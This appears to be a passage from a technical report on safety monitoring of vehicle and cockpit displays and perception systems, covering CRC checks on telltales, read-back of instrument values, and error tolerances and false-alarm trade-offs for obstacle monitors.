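| After the first step | 000110100000 | 000100100000 |
| After the second step | 000010010000 | 000000010000 |
| After the third step | 000000001000 | 000000000011 |
| CRC (last four digits) | **1000** | **0011** |

The golden CRC is 1000. If the fifth pixel fails to light, the hardware calculates 0011 and the monitor raises an alarm. Comparing the two numbers doesn't show how serious the fault is, so the monitor treats one missing pixel the same as a missing symbol.

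Different pictures can share a CRC. The row 00101111, which differs from the correct one in three pixels, also gives 1000. Real checks use longer numbers, which makes this very unlikely. Bhargav and colleagues describe hardware that calculates a 32-bit signature in a similar way. The signature can't literally be unique to the pixels in the region, although they call it unique, because there are far more possible images than signatures. The seat-belt telltale in an example from Android Open Source Project's *Safety design toolchain* is 38 pixels wide and 47 high, which makes 42,864 bits at 24 bits per pixel. But if a fault scrambled the region at random, the chance of a matching signature would be only about 1 in 4.3 billion.

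The check is also quick. In sample code for an RH850 microcontroller in Qt's *Adapting Output Monitor to AUTOSAR*, the monitor requests a CRC, waits for two pauses between pictures and then reads the result. At 60 pictures a second, this takes no more than about 33 milliseconds.

Qt's software reads the CRC after each drawing operation, for the part of the screen that has changed. If a telltale is drawn correctly but corrupted a minute later, the monitor may not detect the corruption until the software next draws that telltale. The system can also request a check of a single telltale at any time, so engineers can close this gap by scheduling regular requests. By default, the software can check up to eight regions at once.

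The exact comparison restricts screen design because the hardware calculates the CRC after blending, so any background that shows through the symbol changes the result. Designers must put each telltale on a solid background, and according to Qt, even an almost solid one can make the check fail. On one newer Qualcomm chip, the calculation can skip transparent pixels, which removes this restriction. Without this feature, a symbol blended over a changing picture needs a different kind of check.

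A match shows only that the checked region held the right pixels when the hardware read them. In the Android example, the seat-belt region covers about 0.13% of a 1920 × 720 screen. Bernal and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that a match shows that the graphics system is working correctly.

### Who draws and who checks in three designs

A monitor adds little if the program that draws the symbol also supplies the expected result. The designs from Qt, Texas Instruments and Google separate these two jobs differently.

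| Design | What draws the telltale | What checks it | Where the reference comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qt Safe Renderer | A dedicated safe renderer | An external monitor process | A layout tool calculates it in advance |
| Texas Instruments AM62x | The R5F processor core | The isolated M4F core | The R5F core loads it into the display hardware |
| Android Display Safety | The high availability renderer | The safety monitor | A compiler generates it from the design file, and a safety engineer approves it |

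The AM62x is a single chip with several processor cores. The main cores draw the speedometer and other graphics, while the R5F core draws the telltales in a separate layer. The display hardware then overlays the layers and calculates a signature for each chosen region.

The R5F draws the symbol and loads its reference, so a fault in that core could corrupt both in the same way. The M4F therefore checks that the R5F has loaded the right reference before comparing that reference with the calculated signature. Texas Instruments also describes a simpler option in which the M4F drives the telltales directly.

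The M4F is isolated from the main cores but shares their power supply and clock, so a fault in either could stop both the drawing and the checking. The chip has voltage, clock and temperature monitors to detect such common-cause failures. Bhargav and colleagues also rely on an external watchdog, a timer that reacts if the chip stops sending it regular signals.

In Google's design for Android cars, described in the Android Open Source Project's *Display Safety*, an Android app called DriverUI draws most of the instrument display, and the high availability renderer draws the telltales. The renderer is a QM component, so the safety case depends on the monitor.

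The reference images come from the designers' files. A compiler draws each telltale without a screen and saves it as an image. The toolchain then produces a report with screenshots. A safety engineer reviews the report and runs a script that records the engineer's name and a hash, a number that would change if anyone altered the report. In the car, the monitor compares the screen with the saved images and logs an error if they don't match. It may ignore pixels that are transparent in the saved images.

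The engineer's review is important because the compiler and the high availability renderer use the same graphics engine, Impeller. If a bug made Impeller draw a symbol in the wrong colour, the error could appear in both the reference image and the screen. The monitor would then find no difference, but the engineer might notice the error in the report.

The Android Open Source Project states that Google's reference version of the safety monitor is not ASIL certified. Car manufacturers are expected to adapt it and have their own version certified. The documents for all three designs come from their suppliers. These documents are good evidence of how the checks should work, but they don't give rates of missed faults or false alarms in cars on the road.

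### Frozen pictures and changing numbers

If the screen freezes while the brake telltale is off, the telltale's region still matches the CRC for the hidden state, so the monitor raises no alarm. If the brakes later fail, the monitor checks the region against the CRC for the lit symbol and soon detects the mismatch. A speedometer frozen at 50 km/h is more dangerous, because the driver may keep trusting it as the car speeds up.

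The AM62x display hardware can compare each region's signature with earlier ones and report a possible freeze when the signature stays the same over several pictures. But a parked car's instruments may not change for minutes, so this check would cause false alarms unless something in the region always moves. Engineers could add a small changing mark to prevent this. The cockpit design in *Method and System for Preventing and Detecting Hazardously Misleading Information* (Wang, 2021) instead has the monitor verify an identification code for each picture.

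Another common check uses a heartbeat, a message a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. In Qt's sample code, the monitor lets the system restart if no heartbeat arrives for two seconds. In the Android design, the high availability renderer covers DriverUI's part of the screen with placeholders when heartbeats are missing. A heartbeat is weaker evidence than a changing picture, because a program can keep sending heartbeats after its pictures stop reaching the screen.

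Checking that the speed is correct is harder than checking that it changes. Qt's CRC check does not support dynamic text, according to its documentation. In principle, engineers could store 261 references for the speeds from 0 to 260 km/h, or ten for each digit position, if the font, position and background never changed. The monitor would also need to know which speed the software had drawn in the picture being checked. If the speed rose from 99 to 100 km/h between drawing and checking, a monitor that used the newer value would raise a false alarm.

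Bernal and colleagues add that the method does not scale to animated telltales or to boxes drawn around detected obstacles. They propose using a graphics processor and drivers developed to a safety standard, so that less depends on checking the output afterwards. The article promotes such products from Arm and CoreAVI, but the limitation it describes is real.

Conrad and colleagues instead measured the light from the panel. They placed eight light sensors next to a picture of a dial speedometer and added a bright glow around the tip of the needle. At 30 km/h, the glow is closest to the third and fourth sensors, so these give the highest readings. By comparing the relative brightness at all eight sensors, the monitor can verify the displayed speed to within about 5 km/h up to 100 km/h, and to within about 10 km/h from there to 140 km/h, the limit for this layout.

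This check covers every step up to the glass, so it can detect panel faults that a CRC misses. But its tolerance is much wider than a CRC's, so a needle pointing to 53 km/h instead of 50 could pass. Eight sensors also can't show whether the numbers on the dial are readable. The researchers tested the check on a demonstrator and suggest combining it with measurements of the current that drives the panel's columns.

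### Protecting camera pictures on the way to the display

Nobody can store a rear-view camera's pictures in advance, but the link that carries them is supposed to deliver exactly the pixels it received. The sender can therefore calculate a CRC for each transmission and send it with the data. The receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results.

MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes a standard that combines such a CRC with two counters. The frame counter reveals lost and repeated pictures. If the receiver gets pictures numbered 41, 42, 42 and 44, it has received 42 twice and missed 43, even though each picture may have a valid CRC. The message counter serves as a timeout if the stream stops. The standard also protects the commands sent to the camera, and a companion standard covers displays.

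These checks detect errors in transmitting the picture, so they would not detect mud covering the lens. A camera that keeps sending the same image under new frame numbers would also pass. Conrad and colleagues suggest detecting a frozen image from a CRC that stays constant, since a live picture should keep changing. How well that works depends on which regions of the picture are checked, because part of a live picture may be permanently black.

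The CRCs on the links also do not detect errors in the processing between the camera and the display. The processor has to flip a rear-view picture from left to right because the camera and the driver face in opposite directions. Flipping changes the pixels, so the processor must calculate a new CRC for the next link. If it fails to flip the picture, a child on the left appears on the right, but the CRC on each link still matches. The flip therefore needs its own check. Processing is harder to check when software enhances or generates the picture.

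### How a matching CRC can accompany the wrong telltale

The monitor needs information on whether the brake telltale should be on before it can choose the right reference image. In Qt's sample code, the monitor receives a message about a change of state, uses it to add the telltale to its list of items to verify, then forwards it to the program that draws the screen. If the message is wrong, both the display and the check will be wrong.

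| Brakes | Message | Screen | CRC comparison | Result for the driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Failed | Telltale on | Match | Correct warning |
| Failed | Failed | Telltale missing | Mismatch | The monitor detects the fault |
| Failed | Working | Telltale off | Match | No warning |
| Working | Failed | Telltale on | Match | Unnecessary warning |

In the third case, the CRC check works correctly, but the driver still gets no warning. A longer CRC wouldn't help, because the pixels already match the message.

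Engineers can protect the brake-status message with its own CRC and counter, which reveal changes and losses on the network. But if the brake controller fails to detect a brake fault, it sends a false message with a valid CRC.

The Android design lets the monitor obtain vehicle data itself to work out which telltales should be on. The monitor can then catch a renderer that ignores or misreads a correct message, but not an error in the source data that reaches them both.

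The link between signals and symbols can also be wrong. In the Android toolchain, an engineer usually writes a file that assigns each vehicle signal to a symbol. If the engineer swaps the brake and anti-lock symbols, and the renderer uses the same assignments, the screen shows the anti-lock symbol when the brakes fail. The monitor detects no error because the symbol matches its reference image. Detecting this mistake requires a test in which a person checks the screen during a real or simulated brake failure.

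### Reading back what a cockpit display shows

Pilots depend on displayed values that change continuously, such as airspeed, altitude and attitude (the aircraft's pitch and roll). A wrong value can be worse than none, because pilots may believe it. The FAA's *Electronic Flight Displays* (2014), which contains non-mandatory guidance for large aircraft, gives example hazard ratings in which losing the attitude display on both pilots' primary screens is major to hazardous, while showing misleading attitude on both is catastrophic.

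The FAA therefore recommends monitoring this information and removing a wrong value from the screen or putting an "X" through it. The processor that produced the wrong value should not also remove it or warn the crew. Even a second processor of the same type may not be independent enough.

A monitor can check a changing display by reading the value back from the picture. Suppose the display moves the horizon line 8 pixels for each degree of pitch. If the attitude sensor reports that the nose is 5° up, the line should be 40 pixels below the fixed aircraft symbol. If the monitor finds it only 24 pixels below, the picture shows a pitch of 3°. The monitor raises an alarm if the 2° difference from the sensor's reading exceeds the tolerance. This method requires the drawing rule, but not a stored picture for every angle.

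Wang's patent describes a system that makes a similar comparison. It keeps a database of the critical symbols in each picture and verifies each symbol's position, shape and colour. Because symbols often overlap, the system can also use a second image in which each symbol has its own code instead of its normal colour. This image shows which symbol each pixel belongs to, so the monitor can tell a hidden symbol from a missing one.

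The patent also criticises several simpler monitors:

- **Comparing two graphics processors of the same kind.** The second is as likely to fail as the first, so about half of the detected failures could be false alarms.
- **Checking only a small test area.** A processor may draw this area correctly and make an error elsewhere.
- **Drawing the reference on the processor being checked.** One fault can then affect both pictures.
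- **Comparing whole pictures without identifying the symbols.** The monitor can't tell the crew which instrument to distrust.

These criticisms are persuasive, but the patent is only evidence that somebody designed a system. It doesn't establish how often the monitor misses a fault.

Like the telltale check, read-back cannot detect an error in the source data. If the sensor reports a pitch of 5° when the true pitch is 2°, a horizon drawn at 5° passes the check. Wang's system therefore also checks the sensor data and the drawing commands before it checks the picture. The FAA recommends testing sensor inputs for range, staleness and validity where possible. An airliner's airspeed reading of 2,000 knots would fail the range test, and a reading several seconds old would fail the staleness test. Neither test catches an error that is plausible and up to date, such as the wrong pitch. Detecting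 that kind of error takes a second sensor. If the two pilots' displays disagree, the standby instrument can serve as an independent third source.

### Graphics processors that nobody can fully verify

Cockpit displays often use graphics processors made for ordinary computers. In *Development Assurance of Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2011), EASA considers it impractical to show that such a chip was developed to aviation standards, because its manufacturer is unlikely to have the necessary records. Experience with earlier models may not help much either, as newer ones can be too different. Thorough testing is worthwhile, but EASA doesn't expect it to prove that a chip has no undocumented functions.

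The memorandum's solution resembles the Simplex approach. Designers add an independent safeguard that detects misleading output and either blocks it or marks it as invalid. If they rely on the pilot to notice an error, they should identify what the pilot would see, hear or feel, and describe how they will test whether pilots recognise it. The guidance is non-binding. EASA issued a revised version in 2018, and the agency's *AMC 20-152A* (2020) gives further guidance on commercial electronic devices.

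If every screen in the cockpit uses the same graphics processor, one design error could affect them all at once. Each monitor would then correctly reject its own screen, leaving the crew with no primary displays. EASA asks designers to show that the monitoring doesn't make the displays unavailable too often in this way. The standby instruments must also keep working after a fault that disables the main screens, because the FAA rates the loss of all attitude displays, including the standby, as catastrophic.

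## Deciding what counts as an error and how much deviation to accept

Unlike a display monitor, an obstacle monitor has no stored icon or drawing rule to check against, so engineers must decide what counts as a detection error before deciding how large an error to accept.

### Why a monitor can't check "detect every pedestrian"

To check the requirement "detect every pedestrian" on the road, a monitor would need to locate every pedestrian itself, and a component that could do this could replace the detector.

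Engineers may also be unable to specify completely what a pedestrian is, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018). They would have to decide, for instance, whether the word covers somebody pushing a bicycle. Developers avoid the problem by training a network on labelled images, but the paper argues that a training set can't replace a specification, because it is always incomplete and may not represent what the car will encounter. In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that learned components are unlikely to reach the very high reliability possible with ordinary software, partly because they lack specifications.

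Monitors therefore check conditions that cover only part of the requirement. Cheng and colleagues list four errors a detector can make: missing an object, reporting one that isn't there, giving an object the wrong class, and giving it the wrong size. A rule about height can catch some size errors. If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 m tall and 20 m away should appear 90 pixels tall. If the detector reports a pedestrian at that distance in a box 300 pixels tall, the person would have to be 6 m tall, so the size, the distance or the class is wrong. Rules that check reported objects, including this one, can't catch a missed pedestrian.

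### Insufficiency of specification

ISO 26262 deals with faults, while a separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken down. It attributes these hazards to two kinds of "functional insufficiency": insufficiency of specification and performance insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a technical limitation, such as a camera's inability to see through fog.

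The SOTIF standard, as quoted in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023), defines an insufficiency of specification as a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that sets off the system's reaction. The definition of insufficiency also covers specifications that leave a system unable to deal with some kinds of foreseeable misuse. The draft of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), gives the example of a system that can't handle uncommon road signs because its specification omits them, and adds that such a gap may be unknown at the time.

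A monitor can meet its specification and still raise an alarm too late if the specification is incomplete. Suppose engineers specify an alarm when the distance to an obstacle falls to v²/(2a), and set the deceleration a to 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, the alarm comes at 33 m. On a wet road where the car can manage only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 42 km/h, even if braking starts at once. The wet road is the triggering condition, and the insufficiency is that the specification has no rule for wet roads. The monitor measured the distance correctly and raised the alarm when the specification required, so a proof that the program meets its specification would not reveal the problem.

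Each remedy has a drawback. If engineers assume a wet road all the time, the car brakes at 50 m in dry weather too, which causes more false alarms. If the car estimates the road's friction, the monitor depends on another input that may be wrong. Engineers could also restrict the system's operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, to dry roads. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that a definition of safety must include enforcing such limits. To enforce this one, the car would have to detect rain reliably.

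### From stopping distance to a position tolerance

Under ISO 21448, engineers set an acceptance criterion that defines how much risk is reasonable. The 2021 draft suggests they could derive a maximum accident rate from traffic statistics, or compare an unwanted push from a lane-keeping system with the effect of a gust of wind. A monitor's tolerance has to follow from such a criterion. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that, for highly automated vehicles, the standard suggests breaking the criterion into performance targets for components but is vague about how to do it.

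For a stationary obstacle, engineers can start from the stopping distance. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) uses a vehicle that travels at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s². Suppose that its planner begins to respond when the detector reports a stopped car 40 m ahead, and that the vehicle should stop at least 2 m short. The monitor compares the detector's distance with a lidar measurement that may be wrong by 0.3 m. The calculation is then:

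1. The planner responds at a reported distance of 40 m.
2. The vehicle travels 13.9 m before the brakes act, which leaves 26.1 m.
3. It travels another 19.3 m while braking, which leaves 6.8 m.
4. The 2 m gap leaves 4.8 m, the largest error in the detector's distance that is still safe.
5. The lidar may be wrong by 0.3 m, so the monitor can accept a difference of 4.5 m.

If the detector reports a stopped car at 40 m, the monitor accepts the output when the lidar measures 36 m and raises an alarm when it measures 35 m. In the 36 m case, even if the car is actually 35.7 m away, the vehicle stops 2.5 m short of it. This tolerance applies only to overestimates of distance. The limit for underestimates depends on comfort and on the traffic behind.

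The result depends much more on the assumptions about braking than on the accuracy of the lidar.

| Assumptions at 50 km/h | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s response, 5 m/s² braking | 13.9 m | 19.3 m | 4.5 m |
| The same, with 4 m/s² braking on a wet road | 13.9 m | 24.1 m | None |
| The same as the first row, but the vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² until it brakes | 14.9 m | 25.2 m | None |
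| 0.5 s response, 8 m/s² braking | 6.9 m | 12.1 m | 18.7 m |

The third row follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, whose safe distance allows for the car speeding up during the response time and then braking only at a comfortable rate (*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, 2023). The fourth row uses the figures from which *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) calculates the severity of a rear-end collision. Where the table shows no tolerance, starting to respond at 40 m would not leave the required gap even with a perfect detector, so the planner must start to respond at a greater distance.

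Sideways errors need a tighter limit. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) treats an error of half a lane's width as critical, because it can put an object in the wrong lane. The paper puts this at about 1 m, although half of a US freeway lane is 1.85 m. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, cite a stricter example, which starts from the rule that a car must stop for a pedestrian on a crossing and derives a requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm. A monitor whose own sensor may be wrong by 20 cm could then accept a difference of only 30 cm. Salay and colleagues find the example compelling but say that it offers no general method for deriving such an accuracy requirement from a driving rule.

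### Why one threshold does not fit every object

Monitors that work with camera images often compare two boxes by their overlap ratio, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In one dimension, if both boxes are w pixels wide and one is shifted s pixels to the side of the other, the ratio is (w − s)/(w + s).

| Object width | Shift | Shared width | Total width | Overlap ratio |
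|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels | 4 pixels | 16 pixels | 24 pixels | 0.67 |
| 200 pixels | 4 pixels | 196 pixels | 204 pixels | 0.96 |
| 200 pixels | 40 pixels | 160 pixels | 240 pixels | 0.67 |

A monitor that requires a ratio of 0.8 would reject a 4-pixel shift in the small object and accept it in the large one. This may be reasonable if both objects are cars. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 1.8 m wide appears 20 pixels wide at 90 m and 200 pixels wide at 9 m. Four pixels correspond to 36 cm at 90 m but less than 4 cm at 9 m.

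The ratio is less suitable for comparing objects of different real widths. A ratio of 0.67 always means a sideways shift of one-fifth of the object's width, which is 10 cm for a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 50 cm for a truck 2.5 m wide. The monitor would require a tolerance five times tighter for the pedestrian, although the clearance a passing car needs doesn't shrink in proportion to the object's width.

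A single limit in metres has problems too. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) counted an object as detected if the detector placed its centre within 2 m of the true position. They point out that an error of 2.1 m then counts as a missed object, even if the car could have coped with it. A cyclist reported 1.9 m too far to the side still counts as detected, although the error might put the cyclist in another lane. Separate limits for errors along and across the road, with the limit along the road depending on speed, would fit the hazards better.

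### How many failed checks should trigger an alarm

At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per check gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. Engineers can reduce false alarms by widening the tolerance, which lets larger errors through, or by waiting for several failed checks in a row before raising an alarm. If the false alarms are independent, meaning that one doesn't make the next more likely, the probability of three in a row is (1/10,000)³, or one in a trillion.

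| Failed checks required | False alarms, if independent | Added delay | Extra distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.6 an hour | None | None |
| Two in a row | One in 2,800 hours | 0.1 s | 3 m |
| Three in a row | One in 28 million hours | 0.2 s | 6 m |

The delays in the table assume that the monitor detects a real error at every check. If it detects the error in only half of its checks, it needs two checks on average to detect it once but 14 to detect it three times in a row. The extra 12 checks take 1.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 36 m.

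The false-alarm figures are even less reliable, because errors in successive frames often have the same cause. A patch of wet road that looks like an obstacle in one frame will probably look like one in the next. Suppose 1 check in 10,000 still gives a false alarm, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. False alarms then come in runs of ten on average, and a run starts about once every 2.8 hours. Since 81% of the runs last at least three checks, a monitor that waits for three failures still raises a false alarm about every 3.4 hours. Waiting removes only about a fifth of the runs and still adds the same 6 m.

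Recorded drives contain much longer runs of detector errors. In one recording analysed by Kaul and colleagues, the software tracked a non-existent object ahead of the car for 19 seconds. In another, a detector missed a real vehicle in the car's path for 160 frames, or about 16 seconds. That detector found 56% of cars overall, so if its misses were independent, the probability of 160 in a row would be about 10⁻⁵⁷. The researchers picked out these examples, but independent errors would hardly ever produce even one.

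Whether errors in successive frames are independent depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues consider a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They argue that rain disturbs each frame separately, so its errors can be treated as independent, but that a reflective car body causes the same error in every frame. They therefore estimate the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors separately for each condition. Engineers should still test the independence assumption for rain, since a drop may stay on the lens for many frames.

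Correlation also makes the false-alarm rate harder to measure. Suppose a test of 100,000 checks, which takes less than three hours, produces ten false alarms. The measured rate is 1 in 10,000, but the formula that Salay and colleagues use for a 99% confidence interval gives an upper limit of about 1.8 in 10,000, or 6.5 an hour. If all ten came from the same puddle, the test observed only one event, and the limit should be much higher. The formula also gives an upper limit of zero when a test finds no errors, so it isn't suitable for very rare errors.

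### Judging an error by its effect on the vehicle

The usual scores for detectors penalize missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane and missing a car 10 m straight ahead equally. A monitor that also treats these errors equally will brake for errors that could do no harm. *MTBF Model for AVs* sets out when an error causes a collision. Missing the car in front has consequences if that car is standing still, but not if it is faster. Detecting a non-existent obstacle becomes dangerous when somebody is following too closely to react to the sudden braking.

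A safety target can be used to work out how many faults a monitor may miss. Salay and colleagues calculate the crash rate by multiplying the frequency of a dangerous scenario, the probability of a perception error that matters in it, and the probability that such an error leads to a crash. Suppose a car comes up behind a stopped vehicle once every 10 hours, and the safety target allows one resulting crash in 10 million hours. At most one in a million of these encounters may then end in a crash. If the network misses the stopped vehicle for a dangerously long time in 1 encounter in 1,000, and every such miss without an alarm ends in a crash, the monitor may overlook at most 1 in 1,000 of those misses. The monitor's miss rate must be measured on encounters in which the network fails, since these may be difficult for the monitor too.

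Kaul and colleagues measure the effect of each error by how hard the car would have to brake. For an object at distance R that the car is approaching at a relative speed Δv, with a response time t, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv·t)).

With a closing speed of 8 m/s and a response time of 0.3 seconds, a stationary object 25 m away requires braking at 1.4 m/s², while one 10 m away requires 4.2 m/s². The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration required at any moment, while the score for a non-existent one is the average deceleration multiplied by the duration, which gives a loss of speed.

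The researchers applied these scores to three perception systems on two public sets of driving recordings, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They set the threshold for a critical error at 4 m/s² for missed objects and 2.5 m/s for non-existent ones. They report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below these thresholds, although their counts imply a share of about 98% or more for non-existent objects in Argoverse 2. The scores are not literal predictions, as the worst non-existent object scored a speed loss of 200 m/s (720 km/h). The car in the recording never slowed down in response, so the required braking kept adding up.

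Judging errors this way requires more assumptions than counting them. The formula doesn't determine whether an object is in the car's path, so Kaul and colleagues first test whether a collision is possible. They draw an ellipse around each vehicle that grows to cover the places it could reach in the next 5 seconds. With their assumed sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², the ellipse extends almost 26 m to each side by then, so two vehicles driving side by side 50 m apart count as a possible collision. About 90% of the cars whose omission they rated as critical in nuScenes were outside the car's path, and the median sideways distance was more than 20 m.

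They also tried a narrower test, which predicts a single path for each vehicle and checks whether the two vehicles would overlap.

| Test for a possible collision (nuScenes) | Critical missed objects | Critical non-existent objects |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere the vehicles could reach | 2,946 | 12,562 |
| One predicted path for each vehicle | 47 | 99 |

The narrower test removes more than 98% of the critical errors, but it can miss a collision that would happen if a vehicle turned or braked. Even the wider test covers only braking up to 3 m/s², which is gentler than an emergency stop. The researchers chose moderate limits because physically possible ones would have flagged nearly every object. The number of dangerous errors in a recording therefore depends mainly on the assumptions about what other drivers will do.

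Kaul and colleagues stress that their scores are for analysing recordings and that a car can't calculate them while driving, because they require the true position of every object. A monitor can use the same formula only by treating the measurements of another sensor, such as lidar, as the true positions. Perception Simplex already does something similar when, before braking, it checks whether a missed obstacle could cause a collision.

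### Measured trade-offs between missed faults and false alarms

The scores also show that one of two perception systems can make fewer errors of one kind but more of the other. AB3DMOT uses lidar, while BEVFusion combines lidar and camera data. The table gives their errors for cars in nuScenes, with each continuous error counted once.

| System | Missed | Non-existent | Critical missed | Critical non-existent |
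|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 36,239 | 696 | 4,816 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 3,440 | 919 | 454 |

BEVFusion reported about a tenth as many non-existent cars as AB3DMOT, but it had 32% more critical misses. We can't tell from these counts alone which system is safer, because they come from the wider collision test and a single confidence setting. A monitor that compares its own sensor readings with AB3DMOT's output would probably encounter many more non-existent objects than one paired with BEVFusion, so engineers need to know which detector a monitor will check before they choose its tolerance.

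*System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off for monitors that judge driving plans. The study simulated a perception failure in each of a set of recorded traffic scenes from Las Vegas, usually by hiding a vehicle from the planner. Each monitor received the missed vehicle's location and had to decide whether the car's plan was still safe.

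Two of the monitors reject a plan if it enters the area the missed vehicle could reach. One assumes this vehicle keeps a constant speed, and the other allows it to speed up or slow down. The rule is hand-written, but the researchers used a neural network to approximate the reachable area. The third monitor, SPARQ, is a neural network trained to predict a safety score for each plan. The following figures, calculated from the published precision and recall, are per 100 plans in the most dangerous class.

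| Monitor | Dangerous plans accepted | Less dangerous plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| SPARQ (learned) | 8 | 36 |
| Reachable area at constant speed | 8 | 171 |
| Reachable area at changing speed | 1 | 231 |

Allowing the missed vehicle to change speed reduced missed faults from eight to one but added 60 false alarms. SPARQ missed as many dangerous plans as the constant-speed rule but raised about a fifth as many false alarms. In two examples, the reachable-area rule rejected every alternative except stopping. SPARQ found a way around the missed vehicle in both, although one of these plans took the car off the road.

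The comparison favours SPARQ in some ways. The same scoring rules produced both the correct answers and SPARQ's training data, while the reachable-area monitors used a different model of how vehicles move. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this difference made those monitors miss some dangerous plans. They also leave for future work how SPARQ performs in unfamiliar places, where a network may do worse.

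These figures can't be converted into false alarms per hour, because every test scene contained a simulated failure, whereas most moments of real driving don't. They also exclude the first and perhaps hardest step, finding the missed vehicle, because each monitor was given the vehicle's location. In a car, another monitor would have to find it, and any vehicle that monitor failed to detect would add to the missed faults in the table.

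## Checking displays whose pixels cannot be fixed in advance

Suppose a car displays its brake telltale over a moving navigation map and lets 20% of the map show through. If the telltale's red value is 200, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the map pixel behind it has a red value of 50, the screen shows 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. When the map moves and the value behind the telltale becomes 100, the screen shows 180. The driver still sees a red brake symbol, but its CRC has changed, so a monitor that compares the CRC with a stored value raises a false alarm.

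To calculate a new CRC for every picture, the monitor would need the map's exact pixels and would have to repeat the blending, including every rounding step. This would make it a second renderer instead of a simple check. Bürkle and colleagues add that calculating a CRC at each drawing step requires expensive hardware changes and may not work for every effect.

A blended telltale has one correct picture, even if it is awkward to calculate, but other displays may have many. In learned image enhancement, a neural network brightens or sharpens a camera picture. In neural rendering, a network draws the picture itself, such as a view of the car from above. In a generated interface, a generative model decides what to show and where to put it. Fraunhofer IOSB's *Generated User Interfaces (GenUIn)* states that the output of such an interface varies and has no deterministic relation to the input.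 One of its examples, meant to prevent motion sickness, is a large "do not read" notice with a sound that grows louder before curves. A smaller notice with different wording might have been just as good, so there is no reference image to store.

### Intel's learned monitor for telltales

Bürkle and colleagues' answer to the blending problem is to compare an abstract description of the telltale instead of its pixels. Their monitor works as follows:

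1. It passes the cropped telltale to ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network. The network's first layer turns the crop into 16,384 numbers that describe simple visual features.
2. It compresses these numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), a method that keeps only the main ways in which the numbers varied among correctly drawn telltales. It then rebuilds the full set from the compressed version.
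3. It measures the distance between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones. This is the anomaly score.
4. If the telltale should be on, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

For example, if the network produces only two numbers and the second is always twice the first in good telltales, as in (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), PCA keeps only the line through these points. A new telltale at (2, 4) lies on the line, so the monitor rebuilds it exactly and its score is zero. A damaged telltale at (2, 1) is off the line. The nearest point on the line is (0.8, 1.6), so the score is the distance between the two points, √(1.2² + 0.6²) ≈ 1.3. Both the network and the PCA come from training images, so the monitor is learned.

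The researchers tested six telltales from Automotive Grade Linux, an open-source project for vehicle software, and added a black edge to each to make the check more robust. For each telltale, they fitted the PCA to 4,000 perfect images with varied backgrounds. They used another 1,800 images to set the threshold at 2.1 times the highest score of any perfect image in that set. The final evaluation used 11,700 images per telltale.

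There were eight types of error. The telltale could be missing altogether, too transparent, the wrong colour or too large. It could also have random pixels missing, whole parts missing, noise across the region, or errors in its "stride" (the spacing of rows in memory), which can slant or scramble a picture. Each type had 1,300 images, so the remaining 1,300 of the 11,700 must have been free of errors.

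The monitor raised no false alarms and missed 1,420 degraded images. It is unclear from the paper whether this figure is for one telltale or all six. The monitor missed about 14% of the degraded images if it is for one, or about 2% if it is for all six. The absence of false alarms is encouraging but is based on few images. At 60 images a second, a monitor would check 1,300 in 22 seconds, though those images would vary much less than the test images did.

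Bürkle and colleagues describe the 1,420 misses as minor errors, mainly slight transparency or small missing parts, that don't affect how well a person can see or understand the telltale. They therefore conclude that the monitor detected all relevant errors. They may well be right, but this is their own judgement, and they report no trial in which drivers tried to read the images. Such a trial needn't be large. If 59 drivers each looked briefly at one of the worst missed images and all of them read it correctly, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of drivers would misread such images.

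The experiment's eight error types also leave out an important fault, the replacement of one telltale with another. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the monitor would reject a perfectly drawn anti-lock symbol in place of the brake symbol.

Because each telltale gets a single score, tolerating one kind of change means tolerating others too. Bürkle and colleagues tried a higher threshold for designers who want very transparent telltales. They report that it still caught all the important errors but was less sensitive to wrong colours and missing parts. They also suggest averaging the score over about 60 pictures so that a brief glitch doesn't cause an alarm, though a lasting fault may then take up to a second to be detected.

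### The search for images that fool the monitor

A learned monitor might accept an image that looks nothing like a telltale. Bürkle and colleagues looked for such images with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates. They started with 1,000 images, each with up to 5% faulty pixels within the telltale's shape, and tried to lower the images' anomaly scores until the monitor accepted one.

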